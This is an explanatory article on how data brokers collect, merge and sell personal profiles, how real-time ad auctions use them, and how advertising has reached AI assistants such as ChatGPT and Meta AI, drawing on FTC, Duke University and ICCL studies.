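# Data Brokers, Targeted Advertising and AI Assistants: How Personal Data Is Collected, Sold and Used

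## How advertising came to depend on personal data

Targeted advertising uses information about people to choose who sees an ad. Shops and charities did this by post for much of the twentieth century. On the web and in phone apps, software now chooses while the page loads, using records of what people have read, bought and searched for. Some of those records come from data brokers, companies that sell or license data about people with whom they have no direct relationship. The US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2014), studied nine data brokers and found that they typically worked without consumers' knowledge. It also acknowledged that consumers benefit from some of the brokers' work, and that brokers sell data for fraud prevention as well as marketing.

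AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, are more recent. They are conversational services that run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Some assistants now carry ads, and their users explain in ordinary sentences what they are looking for.

### Who takes part

The user is the person who reads, scrolls or chats. The publisher owns the site or app and has space on the screen to fill, and an advertiser pays to fill it. The advertiser usually wants a conversion, meaning a purchase, a sign-up or some other action after the ad. An ad platform connects advertisers with publishers and decides whose ad goes where. One kind of ad platform, the ad network, places ads on thousands of sites that it doesn't own. Google and Meta also sell space on their own services. Data brokers supply facts about the user that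 neither the site nor the advertiser has. A third party is any company other than the one whose service the user chose to visit.

An assistant can fill several of these roles at once. OpenAI runs ChatGPT, sells the space in it and picks the ads.

According to *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, by the legal scholar Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014), a web ad typically gets between one and five clicks for every 1,000 people who see it. A network that charges by the click earns nothing from the other 995 or more, so it has a constant incentive to learn more about each viewer. This incentive explains much of the industry's demand for personal data.

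### Two ways to advertise a pram

Suppose a woman expecting her first child wants to buy a pram. She opens an article comparing prams on a parenting magazine's site and sees a pram maker's ad beside it. The magazine could choose the ad from the article's subject alone, without knowing anything about her, and anyone else who opened the page could have seen the same ad. Contextual targeting means choosing ads this way, based on what is on the screen now, such as the page, the query or the current chat.

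Suppose an ad network supplies ads to a magazine, a pregnancy advice site and a shop that sells cots, and has recorded a woman's visits to all three for a month. When she looks up a football score one evening, the network shows her an ad for a pram, though nothing on the page relates to babies. This is behavioural targeting, which means choosing ads for a person from a record of what that person did earlier. The network can also add her to a segment, a named group of people whom companies sell or target together, such as "expectant parents". A life insurer or a car maker can then pay to reach the same group.

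An ad network with data on individuals can reach a newspaper's readers without buying space in the newspaper. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a newspaper read by many golfers, which could once charge for advertising golf clubs to them. A network that has data showing who plays golf can instead show those people the ad on an obscure site where space is cheap. The editor of *The Atlantic*, whom Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes, complained that networks could "snatch our audience right out from underneath us".

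Advertising funds online newspapers, email accounts, translation tools and video, but it is harder to say how much of that funding depends on tracking people. This complicates the usual defence of behavioural targeting, that it pays for free content. A study by Beales, sponsored by an advertising trade association, found that advertisers paid about 2.7 times as much for behaviourally targeted ads as for ads that a network placed at random. But random placement is a weak comparison, because contextual ads, such as a pram ad beside an article about prams, aren't placed at random either. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that Beales did not compare behavioural ads with contextual ones.

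### How companies recognise the same person again

The advertising network could show a pram advert on the football page only because it recognised the visitor as someone who had also read pregnancy advice. It needed an identifier to do this, which is a value that lets companies recognise a person or device again.

The oldest identifier on the web is the cookie. On its own, a web server treats each page request as if it came from a new visitor. This made it hard to build an online shop, because the contents of a basket would be lost between clicks. In 1994 Lou Montulli, a programmer at the browser company Netscape, solved the problem with the cookie, a small text file that the server sends to the browser. The browser stores the file and sends it back on the next visit. If the file contains a unique number, the server can use it to recognize a returning visitor.

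Ad networks can track people across sites even though, in principle, only the site that set a cookie can read it. This is possible because a single page usually comes from many servers. The magazine's own server sends the article, but the ad beside it comes from the ad network's server, which can also set a cookie, called a third-party cookie. When the woman visits the cot shop and the football site, her browser fetches ads from the same network and sends back the same number each time. This gives the network a list of the pages she visited that carried its ads.

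Cookies are an imprecise way to track people because they identify a browser. One person with two browsers looks like two people, and a family that shares a laptop looks like one person. Apple's Safari browser blocks third-party cookies by default, and Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that cookies rarely work inside phone apps.

On phones, the advertising ID serves the same purpose. The operating system gives each device a long string of characters, which apps can read and pass on to other companies. If a weather app and a pregnancy app both report the same string, their data is about the same phone, even if neither app has the owner's name.

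An email address can link even more of a person's activity, because people use the same one on a laptop, on a phone and at the till. Companies often exchange it as a hashed identifier, which is a fixed string that a mathematical function produces from the address. The string is random-looking, but the same address always produces the same string. If a pram shop and an ad platform both hold the woman's address, they can each hash it, compare the results and find that they know the same customer. She can clear her cookies in a few seconds, but few people change their email address to escape ads.

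Companies use identifiers to recognise a person and tracking pixels to record what that person does. A tracking pixel is code on a site or app that reports visitors' actions to another company. Early versions were invisible images one pixel wide, hence the name. If a shop puts an ad platform's pixel on its pages, the platform learns that a visitor looked at a cot and, later, that she bought it. Pixels in emails let the sender see that somebody has opened the message. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius, they can also tie an email address to a cookie profile. So when the visitor opens the shop's newsletter, a month of browsing recorded without her name can be linked to her email address. Linking identifiers until several records point to one person or household is called identity resolution.

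### Selling data, sharing data and selling access

Companies often promise never to sell personal data. A company can keep that promise and still use personal data to choose every ad it shows, because it can make money from a profile without selling it.

Selling data means giving a buyer a copy, or a licence to use one, for a price. A data broker that charges a pram maker for a file of expectant parents has sold data, and the pram maker can combine the file with its own records. Sharing data also gives someone else a copy, but without charging for it. For example, a cot shop that installs a platform's pixel sends the platform a stream of its customers' actions and gets better measurement of its ads in return. For the customer, the difference is small, since another company has her data either way.

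A company that sells access to people keeps the data about them. The advertiser supplies an ad and perhaps a description of the people it wants to reach, and the company delivers the ad to them. This practice is older than computers. *The “Junk Mail” Men* (Saturday Evening Post, 2019) describes how mid-century American businesses rented out their customer lists for a single use. To prevent reuse, some owners addressed and mailed the advertiser's letters themselves. Others handed over the list but added dummy names so that they could detect a second mailing.

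OpenAI has set up ChatGPT's advertising in the same way. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026), it promised never to sell users' data to advertisers. It began testing ads three weeks later. According to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), advertisers would receive only aggregate figures, such as numbers of views and clicks, and OpenAI would match ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's past interactions with ads.

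Selling access instead of the data itself helps protect people, because an advertiser can't lose, resell or misuse a file it never received. But it doesn't limit what the platform collects or infers for its own use, and advertisers can sometimes still learn who people are. Anyone who answered one of those mid-century letters with an order, for example, gave the merchant a name and address.

### From mailing lists to chat windows

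The trade in personal data grew out of credit files and mailing lists. In the nineteenth century the Mercantile Agency, the forerunner of Dun & Bradstreet, tried to keep a file on every American who might ever seek commercial credit. Weinberg (2018), in *Know Everything That Can Be Known About Everybody*, draws a lesson from it about Equifax and today's other data brokers. Mailing lists had become a serious business by the 1940s. A merchant could rent the names of "Buyers of Fountain Pens" for about $20 per 1,000, test the list on 3,000 of them and, if enough people ordered, write to half a million. By the mid-1960s American companies were spending $2.4 billion on direct mail, close to what they spent on television. The journalist Calvin Trillin reported in 1966 that some people in the trade already expected computers to produce master lists of all magazine readers and all gadget buyers one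 day.

Marketers also learned to infer people's habits and preferences from where they lived. The Senate Commerce Committee, in *A Review of the Data Broker Industry* (2013), traced this practice to the introduction of ZIP codes, the American postal codes, in 1963. Direct mail companies used the code alone to guess which magazines people read, what food they ate and which party they supported. In 1974 the social scientist Jonathan Robbin refined the method with PRIZM, which combined ZIP codes with census data and consumer surveys.

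During the 1970s and 1980s, a handful of computerised credit bureaus bought out hundreds of local ones, according to Financial History (2017), and the survivors moved into marketing. Equifax stopped selling its credit-based marketing lists in August 1991, citing fears about privacy. US law bars the use of credit reports for marketing, except when lenders or insurers make firm offers of credit or insurance to people they have screened in advance. Marketing profiles from other sources, such as surveys and public records, have had far less protection.

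The first well-known banner ad appeared on the site HotWired in 1994. That year, Netscape added cookies to its browser without telling users. In 1997 the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose engineers write the internet's technical standards, published a standard that urged browser makers not to let third parties set cookies without the user's consent. Advertising companies protested, and a founder of DoubleClick, an early ad network, said that such a default would amount to a ban because 99% of people would see no reason to change it. Netscape and Microsoft, whose browsers dominated the market, ignored the standard.

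Google, which owned the leading search engine, bought DoubleClick in 2007 and could then see visits to other companies' sites. Facebook, which had begun without ads, built its own ad system around what members did while logged in. In the early 2010s, Apple and Google added advertising IDs to their phones. The older business of selling lists continued, and the Senate Commerce Committee found that by 2013 data brokers were also selling digital products that targeted online ads using information about people's offline lives.

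For a few years, the third-party cookie seemed likely to disappear. Google launched Privacy Sandbox in 2019 to develop a more private replacement (SiliconANGLE, *Google scales back cookie-focused Privacy Sandbox initiative*, 2025). Google's choice mattered more than any other company's because over two-thirds of internet users worldwide use its Chrome browser (EMARKETER, *Google backs off third-party cookie ban amid regulatory pressure*).

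In July 2024 Google dropped its plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome. The following April it announced that Chrome would not show users a new prompt about them either (Chavez, 2025, *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome*). In October 2025 Google also retired most of the replacement tools, citing low adoption as one reason (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*). Nearly thirty years after the 1997 standard, Chrome, the most popular browser, still allows third-party cookies unless users block them in the settings or use Incognito mode, which blocks them by default.

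Ads reached AI assistants during the same period. By 2024 Microsoft had put search ads into its assistant Copilot, and Google was adding ads to the AI summaries above its search results. OpenAI said at the time that it had no current interest in ads within ChatGPT. *From chatbots to adbots* (Privacy International, 2024) advised readers to be sceptical, since Google's search results, Facebook and Instagram had all once been free of ads too. On 16 December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with Meta AI to choose ads on its other services. Someone who chats about hiking, for example, may later see ads for hiking boots (Meta, 2025). OpenAI did begin testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by October it had more than 100,000 advertisers and offered ads in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Google may bring ads to Gemini next, based on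 a job listing reported in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026).

A single service can now use both contextual and behavioural targeting. An ad based on the current chat is contextual, like a pram ad beside an article about pregnancy, while an ad based on last month's chats is behavioural. People already stated what they wanted in search queries, though usually briefly. They arrive at ChatGPT "with clear goals", as OpenAI put it in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and they often explain them at length. An ad network may need a month of page visits to infer that a woman is probably pregnant, but she may tell an assistant that she is, and mention her due date, her budget and the four flights of stairs up to her flat.

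## How data brokers build and sell profiles

Suppose the woman who wants a pram buys a cot first and gives the shop her email address for the receipt. The shop now has a record of her email address, the product, the price and the date. If it sells that record, a company she has never heard of can combine it with her address history and an estimate of her income. The nine brokers in the FTC's 2014 study bought or copied all their data from other sources rather than collecting it directly from consumers.

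### Where the records come from

Eight of those nine brokers bought data from commercial sources. Records from retailers and catalogue companies could show what a person bought, when, for how much and with what kind of payment. One company that supplied the nine had combined the purchase histories of 190 million people from more than 2,600 merchants. Loyalty cards make such records more useful because they attach a name to purchases at the till, even when the customer pays in cash.

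Government records cover things that people can't easily keep private. American state and local offices hold deeds, mortgages, tax assessments, court judgments, divorce records and hunting licences, and a property file may list the number of bathrooms. Some brokers pay people to visit local offices and copy the files. However, the FTC counted at least 22 states that prohibited commercial use of voter registration records. People also supply facts themselves when they fill in a warranty card, a survey or a competition form. One broker had sorted such answers from more than 240 million people into 1,000 categories of interest.

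Phone apps are a newer source. Developers often build in a software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code from another company. If the user has let the app see the phone's location, the SDK can send that location to its maker. For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*, a Duke University study, Sherman, Barton and colleagues (2023) asked brokers where their data came from. Two location brokers named SDKs, and one of them relied on SDKs almost entirely. A broker of contact lists claimed more than 900 sources, including social media accounts, online purchases and credit reports. The researchers did not try to verify these answers.

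Data also comes from cars and televisions. The brokers in the FTC's study got sales, repair and warranty records that originally came from car dealers. General Motors is on California's 2026 list of data brokers, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026). Samba TV, which collects viewing data from smart televisions, appears in *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), a study of what brokers send to people who ask for their own data. Some brokers also keep data from bid requests, the messages that describe an ad space and its viewer to possible bidders in an automated auction.

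The nine data brokers in the FTC's study got most of their commercial data from other brokers. Seven of the nine bought data from or sold it to each other, and one got people's contact details from twenty sources. Someone who finds a mistake in their file might have to trace it through several companies to learn who made it.

It is just as hard to check whether people agreed to the sale. Only two of the nine brokers had contracts requiring their sources to guarantee that people had received notice of the sharing and a chance to refuse. Five of the 12 brokers the Duke team contacted said people had opted in. But Sherman and colleagues point out that a broker may count people as having opted in merely because they used an app with a privacy policy.

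### How three records become one person

Suppose a broker has bought three records about the same woman. Each contains a hash of her email address that begins with 7f3a.

| Source | Hashed email | What else the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Cot shop | 7f3a… | A cot, $240, 3 March |
| Pregnancy app | 7f3a… | Her phone's advertising ID and a due date in June |
| Competition form | 7f3a… | Her name, age and home address |

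The shop doesn't have her home address, and the app's maker doesn't have her name. The broker's software finds the same string in all three records and merges them under the broker's own ID number. The merged profile shows that a named woman at a particular address has bought a cot, is due to give birth in June and has a phone with a known advertising ID, a combination that none of the three sources could have sold on its own.

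The broker can now use her address as an identifier too, matching it to property records to add the home's value and whether she owns it. It can also group her with everyone else at the address as a household, so her partner may start to see ads for prams even though he has never opened the app.

Location data can reveal the same address without an email. A phone that spends most nights in one building probably belongs to someone who lives there. One location broker told the Duke team that this would be an easy way to work out where people lived, even on a military base. Both location brokers the team spoke to called their data anonymised because each phone had a device ID instead of a name. Yet one offered to take a list of named people and add their habits and interests, inferred from GPS data. Sherman and colleagues observe that it could only do that if it could match device IDs to names.

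Matching can also attach one person's history to someone else. Some brokers store a long list of events and assemble a profile only when a client asks for one. In a hypothetical example from the FTC, Jane Doe gives 123 Main Street as her address when she opens a bank account in August. A fraudulent transaction involves the same address in September, and in December someone at that address opens a phone account in the name of a man recorded as dead ten days earlier. A search for Jane Doe returns both events, though the address is the only thing in the file that connects her to them.

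A profile built from store receipts and property records is of little use to a website that can identify only a visitor's browser. Brokers link profiles to browsers through a process called onboarding. A broker buys a list of registered users from a site where people log in and compares it with its own list. If Jane Doe appears on both, the site alerts the broker when she next logs in, and the broker places a cookie in her browser with labels such as "Sophisticated Shopper". The brokers told the FTC that these cookies contained no names or email addresses, but advertisers could still use them to reach her on other sites for as long as the cookie stayed in her browser.

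### Why hashing does not make data anonymous

Companies often describe hashed data as anonymous because a hash looks random and nobody can simply run the function backwards. FTC staff rejected this argument in *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024). The broker in the example above didn't need to reverse a hash, because 7f3a… linked the three records just as effectively as the woman's email address would have.

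A company can often reverse a hash anyway by guessing the original data. US phone numbers have ten digits, so there are at most ten billion of them. A computer can hash every one, store the results and then look up any hash it receives. Social Security numbers have nine digits, so there are at most a billion. Ed Felten, a former chief technologist at the FTC, wrote in 2012 that reversing a hashed Social Security number took less time than getting a cup of coffee, and by 2024 the FTC's staff said it took seconds. Nobody can list every possible email address, but a company with a large customer file can hash the addresses it already has and look for a match. The FTC alleged that the counselling service BetterHelp sent hashed email addresses to Facebook knowing that Facebook would work out whose they were.

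A company can partly protect addresses by mixing a secret value into each one before hashing it, so that outsiders without the secret can't check their guesses. But two companies that want to match their customers must use the same secret, which lets them recognise the same people again. Hashing still makes a stolen list harder to read, and a partner learns little from it about customers the partner has never come across.

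### How brokers turn facts into segments

Brokers sell facts about people and the conclusions they draw from those facts. Some conclusions are simple. In the FTC's examples, a boating licence suggests an interest in boating, and owning two Fords suggests loyalty to Ford. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes how someone who often visits sites about cars and football might be labelled a male sports enthusiast, which would be wrong for the many women who visit those sites.

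Some segments are simple filters on this data. "Soccer Moms", for example, might contain all women aged 21 to 45 who have children and have bought sporting goods in the last two years. Other segments come from statistical models. A broker takes the people who bought camping gear last year, works out what they have in common and searches its database for similar people. It can then sell this group as "Consumers Interested in Buying Camping Gear", though some of them may never have camped. The same method can predict who will dispute a credit card charge or respond to advertising for medicines.

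Some segments group people by poverty, age or ethnicity. "Rural Everlasting" contained single people over 66 with little education and low net worth, and "Urban Scramble" had a high concentration of low-income Latino and African-American consumers. Even a harmless label can be used in more than one way. The FTC noted that a motorcycle shop might send a discount to people in "Biker Enthusiasts", while an insurer might treat the same label as a sign of risky behaviour.

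Independent checks have found many mistakes in this kind of data. *What do they know about me?* (2015) found in a user study that many behavioural profiles contained inaccuracies. *Towards Data Quality Assessment in Online Advertising* (2017) compared one provider's labels with survey agencies' data on the same audience and found that the labels' accuracy ranged from 0.29 to 0.49. Both studies are old, but a more recent one, *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance*, found similar problems. Four brokers returned vague inferences, with several age ranges for one person or contradictory interests. The researcher also received a stranger's personal details.

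The files the Duke team bought had similar problems. Some records gave two children in one field and three in another, and one listed a member of the armed forces as having all 15 of the health conditions on offer, including Alzheimer's, osteoporosis and emphysema. In a file on active-duty personnel around Washington, 51% were women and 72% were Republicans, compared with about 17% and 34% in the forces as a whole. Sherman and colleagues suggest the broker may have drawn its data from an unusual group, so the skew doesn't prove the individual entries were false.

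Brokers claim much better results. In another Duke study, *Data Brokers and the Sale of Americans' Mental Health Data*, Kim (2023) recorded one broker's claim that its predictions of illness were 77% to 85% accurate when compared with pharmaceutical data. Another broker said its data was ten times more accurate than its competitors'. Kim generally could not find out how the brokers arrived at these figures.

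Advertisers can tolerate a lot of error. If 2% of adults are expecting a child, and 20% of the people in an "expectant parents" segment are, then four in five people in the segment are mislabeled. A pram maker that uses the segment still reaches ten times as many expectant parents per ad as it would by picking adults at random. Errors matter much more to a woman whose insurer or bank uses the same label to make a decision about her.

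### What brokers sell, and to whom

Marketing brokers sell lists of people with chosen traits. A lender can ask for people labelled "Financially Challenged", for example, and send them an ad for a subprime loan. Brokers also fill gaps in a client's own customer records. A shop can send in names and addresses and get back phone numbers, incomes and religions. Retailers, lenders, travel sites and cable companies can all use these services. Five of the nine brokers the FTC studied sold marketing products, which brought in about $196 million in 2012.

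Risk-scoring brokers help clients decide whether to trust a customer. Banks use these brokers to confirm identities, as US law requires, and other companies use them to spot fraud. The client may receive a score and the reasons for it, such as a Social Security number that belongs to a dead person or a home address that is a prison. Some brokers also supply quiz questions whose answers a thief wouldn't find in a stolen wallet. These products brought in about $178 million, nearly as much as marketing products, and are the clearest case of brokers' files protecting the people in them. The products also give brokers a reason to keep old addresses, which are useless for sending catalogues but help verify someone's identity.

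People-search brokers sell mainly to individuals. A customer types in a name or a phone number and may get back a person's past addresses, relatives, criminal record and property. People use these sites to find old friends or to look into a neighbour or a possible partner. In 2012 the three people-search brokers in the study together took in about $53 million.

Location brokers sell data on phones' movements, or analyses based on it. The two the Duke team spoke to had very different rules. One refused to sell data around military bases, schools, hospitals and abortion clinics, though it couldn't say how large the excluded areas were. The other said it worked entirely on national security, defence and police matters, usually through contracts rather than directly with government agencies. About 110 brokers told California they collect precise location data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data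 Brokers and Their Practices Unmasked* (2026).

Data brokers also sell to buyers other than advertisers. In California's latest disclosures, dozens of brokers reported selling data to, or sharing it with, the federal government, law enforcement or countries that the United States treats as adversaries, according to The Capitol Forum's *Privacy Policy* (2026). The buyers also included companies that develop generative AI.

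### What a profile costs

The best public evidence on prices comes from researchers who posed the question as customers. For the military study, the Duke team searched the websites of 533 brokers and found thousands of mentions of soldiers and veterans. It then contacted 12 brokers and bought data from three, first through a US web domain and later through a .asia domain with an internet address in Singapore. The US Military Academy paid for the research, which aimed to find out whether a foreign government could buy such data. The study refers to the brokers by number, and these are six of its eight purchases:

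| Domain | Broker | What the file contained besides names and contact details | People | Price per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 3 | 15 health conditions | 15,000 | $0.22 |
| US | 4 | Nothing further | 5,000 | $0.125 |
| US | 6 | Religion, politics, net worth, credit rating | 4,951 | $0.213 |
| .asia | 3 | Nothing further | 5,000 | $0.32 |
| .asia | 4 | Marital status, home value, interest in gambling | 5,000 | $0.12 |
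| .asia | 6 | Religion, credit rating, children's ages and sexes | 5,048 | $0.25 |

Bulk buyers pay far less per person. Broker 6 quoted 20 cents each for 2,500 people and one cent each for 1.5 million or more. Broker 7 quoted half a cent to add a date of birth, one cent to add net worth and 1.5 cents to add a credit rating, though the team bought nothing from it.

Some brokers tried to vet the buyer. Two refused to deal with a customer that had no website, and Broker 6 would not sell health data about the armed forces. Other checks were easy to avoid. Broker 4 wanted to verify the team's identity if it paid by credit card but waived the check for payment by bank transfer. It was also uneasy about the .asia domain and withheld income and credit data, but it sold the rest and suggested buying 100,000 records at once. The transfers came from Duke, so a careful seller could have noticed that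 a university was paying. Twelve brokers chosen by the researchers can't establish how the whole industry behaves, but a buyer turned away by one of them could go to another.

In a two-month study of mental-health data, Kim approached 37 brokers and told them she was a researcher. Of these, 26 replied and 11 were willing to sell. One offered names and postal addresses of people with depression, bipolar disorder, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, and pointed her to a list titled "Anxiety Sufferers". Another charged 20 cents a record for 10,000 records and six cents a record for 435,780. Some annual licences cost $75,000 to $100,000. These prices are hard to compare because it was often unclear whether the records included names. Kim received free samples but did not buy the data, according to *Data Brokers Selling Sensitive Mental Health Data, Research Finds*, which summarises a report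 by NBC News, so her study did not test whether brokers would deliver what they offered.

The broker with the named lists would not release them until it had approved a sample of Kim's letter. It rejected her first draft, which mentioned depression and anxiety, and asked her to edit it. This review might spare people an upsetting letter, but Kim saw no sign that the broker would check what a buyer sent or how the buyer used the names afterwards.

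### How many brokers there are

California keeps one of the few official counts of data brokers. Companies that operated as data brokers in the previous year must register each January and describe what they collected and who received it, according to CalPrivacy's *California Data Broker Registry*. About 570 firms were registered in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026). Captain Compliance's *CalPrivacy Fines SalesIntel $36,400 as California's Data Broker Enforcement Blitz Accelerates* reported that 654 brokers were taking part in the state's separate system for deletion requests by 25 August.

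The true number is probably higher. Michael Macko, who heads enforcement at the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, said in May that he was not convinced every broker had registered, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Ratchets Up Probes Into Data Brokers* (2026). Even the financial data company S&P Global missed the 2025 deadline, apparently because of an administrative slip, according to Wyrick Robbins' *CalPrivacy's Latest Data Broker Crackdown*. Brokers also write their own entries, although a false one can cost them $200 for each day it stays on the register.

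Estimates of the industry's revenue deserve more caution than the count of firms. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) refers to a "billion-dollar industry", and Sherman and colleagues to a multi-billion-dollar one. The total depends heavily on which companies and products are included. Sherman and colleagues include apps that sell data about their own users, and they list Experian and Oracle as brokers, which also earn money from other work. The FTC's figure of $426 million for 2012 has a clearer basis because it came from the brokers' answers to official orders, but it covers only nine companies and leaves out their credit-reporting products.

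## How a profile decides which ad a person sees

A label such as "expectant parents" affects what a person sees only when a company uses it to choose an ad. On most websites and apps, companies do this through real-time bidding, an automated auction for one ad space that takes place while the page or app loads. IAB Tech Lab (2026), which writes the industry's technical standards, reports that companies now trade more than $200 billion of digital advertising in the United States through these auctions and other automated deals.

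### From page load to purchase

The woman who wants a pram opens a football app to check a score, and the app has room for one ad. Its ad server, the program that fills the space, first looks for a campaign that the publisher has sold directly to an advertiser. If there isn't one, the server requests bids, usually from several ad exchanges (the companies that run the auctions) at once. PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab finally defines what a programmatic auction actually is* (2026) describes what happens next, based on a guide that IAB Tech Lab published in June.

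An exchange checks that the seller has the right to sell the ad space. It can then add data about the viewer. This step, which the industry calls enrichment, is one point where brokers' data is used. The app may have supplied only her phone's advertising ID, but if the exchange has licensed a broker's file that lists the same ID under "expectant parents", it can attach that label.

The exchange then sends bidders a request describing the ad space and the viewer. Bidders are companies that buy space for many advertisers. Not every bidder gets every request, because some don't want traffic from certain countries and the exchange's software may predict that others won't respond. Each recipient can look up the advertising ID in its own records and in any broker data it has licensed. It then returns a price and an ad, or declines.

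The exchange rejects bids that arrive late, fall below the minimum price or come from advertisers the publisher has blocked. Price matters a lot in choosing among the remaining bids, but few auctions depend on it alone. For example, a broadcaster may have promised one advertiser not to show a competitor's ad in the same break, or an advertiser may not want anyone to see its ad more than three times a day. This time the pram maker wins, and its ad appears under the football score.

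Measurement can take much longer than the auction. If the woman later buys the pram, the ad network searches its records for ads she saw beforehand. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (Hogan, Chator and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule called "last touch", which gives all the credit to the most recent ad view. The advertiser then spends more on the ads and audiences with the most credited sales. But the rule credits an ad even if the woman had already decided to buy that pram.

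### What a bid request contains

Most exchanges and bidders use the same format, OpenRTB, which IAB Tech Lab maintains. A request is a set of named fields, and the table shows some of the fields in version 2.5, with invented values for the woman's phone.

| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `imp.banner` | Size of the ad space | 320 × 50 |
| `imp.bidfloor` | Minimum price per 1,000 views | $2 |
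| `app.name` | The app she is using | A football app |
| `device.ifa` | Her phone's advertising ID | 8c1e… |
| `device.ip` | Her internet address | 203.0.113.7 |
| `device.model`, `device.os` | Type of phone and its software | A two-year-old Android phone |
| `device.geo` | Location, sometimes as GPS coordinates | Her street |
| `user.buyeruid` | The bidder's own ID for her | 55217 |
| `user.yob`, `user.gender` | Year of birth and gender | 1994, F |
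| `user.data` | Segments from data suppliers | "Expectant parents" |
| `tmax` | Time allowed for bids, in milliseconds | 120 |

A request from a website can also include the address of the page and of the page that led there. If the page is about miscarriage or debt, its address alone may be sensitive. The standard fields don't include the viewer's name, but a company that has bought a file linking advertising IDs to names can look the name up.

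OpenRTB requires very few of these fields. IAB Tech Lab marks some optional fields as "recommended", meaning they are customary. It says this isn't advice to send them, but warns that some companies may refuse to trade without them. According to the FTC, buyers have historically pushed publishers to share as much user data as possible, particularly location and cookie data, in return for higher valuations. A publisher can leave optional fields blank to protect its readers, but it may earn less for the ad space.

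### Why losing bidders also receive the data

A bidder needs to know something about the viewer to work out what a view is worth, and the exchange doesn't know who will win until the bids come in. The exchange therefore has to send the data to every company it invites to bid, although only one will show an ad. The FTC says an auction may reach dozens of bidders and that few, if any, technical controls prevent the losers from keeping the data.

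Some businesses take part in ad auctions to collect the data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, explains that a broker that does this needs no agreement with the app, because the ad companies it deals with are already connected to most sites and apps. The FTC alleged that the data broker Mobilewalla kept data from auctions it had lost, even though the exchanges prohibited uses other than advertising. The case led to a ban on Mobilewalla collecting or keeping auction data for any purpose except taking part in auctions.

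The best-known estimate of how often this happens comes from *The Biggest Data Breach*, published in May 2022 by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group that was then involved in court cases over real-time bidding. The ICCL estimated that companies sent 294 billion broadcasts a day about people in the United States and 197 billion about people in Europe, or 178 trillion a year in total. That is an average of 747 a day per person in the United States and 376 in Europe.

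ICCL took the totals from 30 days of industry figures from a confidential source, so outsiders can't check them. It used population statistics to calculate the number per person. The American average of 747 doesn't match the total, because 294 billion divided by about 330 million people is nearly 900. It does match a simple average of ICCL's results for the 50 states and Washington, DC, which gives Wyoming as much weight as California. ICCL considers its totals low because they leave out Facebook and Amazon.

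These numbers count broadcasts rather than ads, and one ad space can produce several broadcasts because the publisher may ask several exchanges for bids. Precise location is an optional field, so ICCL overstates when it describes each broadcast as exposing a person's activity and location. ICCL also reported that Google allowed 4,698 companies to receive auction data about people in the United States, though any one request goes to far fewer. Even if the estimate of broadcasts were ten times too high, the average American's phone and computer would have set off dozens a day.

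### What a profile adds to a bid

Bidders can work out what one view is worth with a short formula:

**bid = value of a conversion × probability of conversion given the profile**

Suppose a shop earns $50 from each baby carrier it sells, ignoring the cost of the carrier. Without any information about the viewer, the shop expects 2 in 10,000 views of its ad to lead to a sale, so one view is worth $50 × 0.0002, or one cent ($10 per thousand views). If a profile puts the viewer among expectant parents, and 10 in 10,000 views by that group lead to a sale, one view is worth $50 × 0.001, or five cents ($50 per thousand views).

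The profile has added four cents to the value of each view. If the shop could still buy views at the old price, it would recover the cost of a 20-cent broker's record after five views. The Duke researchers paid close to 20 cents for several of their files.

Profiles also help advertisers avoid wasting money. If the woman bought a carrier yesterday, the shop should bid almost nothing. If she has one in her online basket, she will probably buy it, but an ad may barely raise the chance that she does. A careful advertiser would therefore base its bid on how much the ad raises that chance, because bidding on the total chance means paying the most for people who were going to buy anyway.

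Whether publishers gain is less clear. Suppose half the viewers are expectant parents, half are golfers, and the only bidders are a pram maker and a golf club maker. Each company values a thousand views by its own likely customers at $50 and views by the other group at nothing. The winner pays the second-highest bid, as in some auctions. Without profiles, each company bids $25 and the publisher gets $25. With profiles, one bids $50, the other bids nothing, and the publisher gets only its minimum price.

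If a second pram maker and a second golf club maker join the bidding, profiles lead two companies to bid $50 for every view, so the publisher gets $50 instead of the $25 it still gets without profiles. Targeting can therefore raise or lower a publisher's income, depending on how many advertisers want the same person.

### Open exchanges and closed platforms

Google owns the ad space, runs the auction and holds the profiles on its search pages and YouTube, as Meta does on Facebook and Instagram. Advertisers don't receive a bid request for each viewer. A shop can set a budget and a goal, such as more sales, and let the platform estimate how likely each user is to buy. The shop can also upload its customers' hashed email addresses, and the platform matches them to users to form a custom audience.

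Selling access this way avoids sending a description of each viewer to dozens of bidders. But the platform still collects data through its tracking pixels on other websites. The advertiser has to rely on the platform's estimates of who will buy.

Google sells ad space on its own services and also runs a large exchange for other publishers. ICCL found that it sent 21% of the auction broadcasts in Europe, more than any other company.

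### What tracking is worth to publishers

Later studies came closer than Beales's to comparing behavioural ads with contextual ones. They compared ads shown with a cookie to ads shown without one, and advertisers could use the subject of the page in both cases.

Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti (2019), in *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues*, studied millions of ads that one media company sold on 60 websites during a week in May 2016. In open auctions, a thousand views sold for an average of $1.18 with a cookie and $0.74 without one. But the visitors without cookies also differed in other ways, such as more of them using Safari or a phone, so their views might have sold for less anyway.

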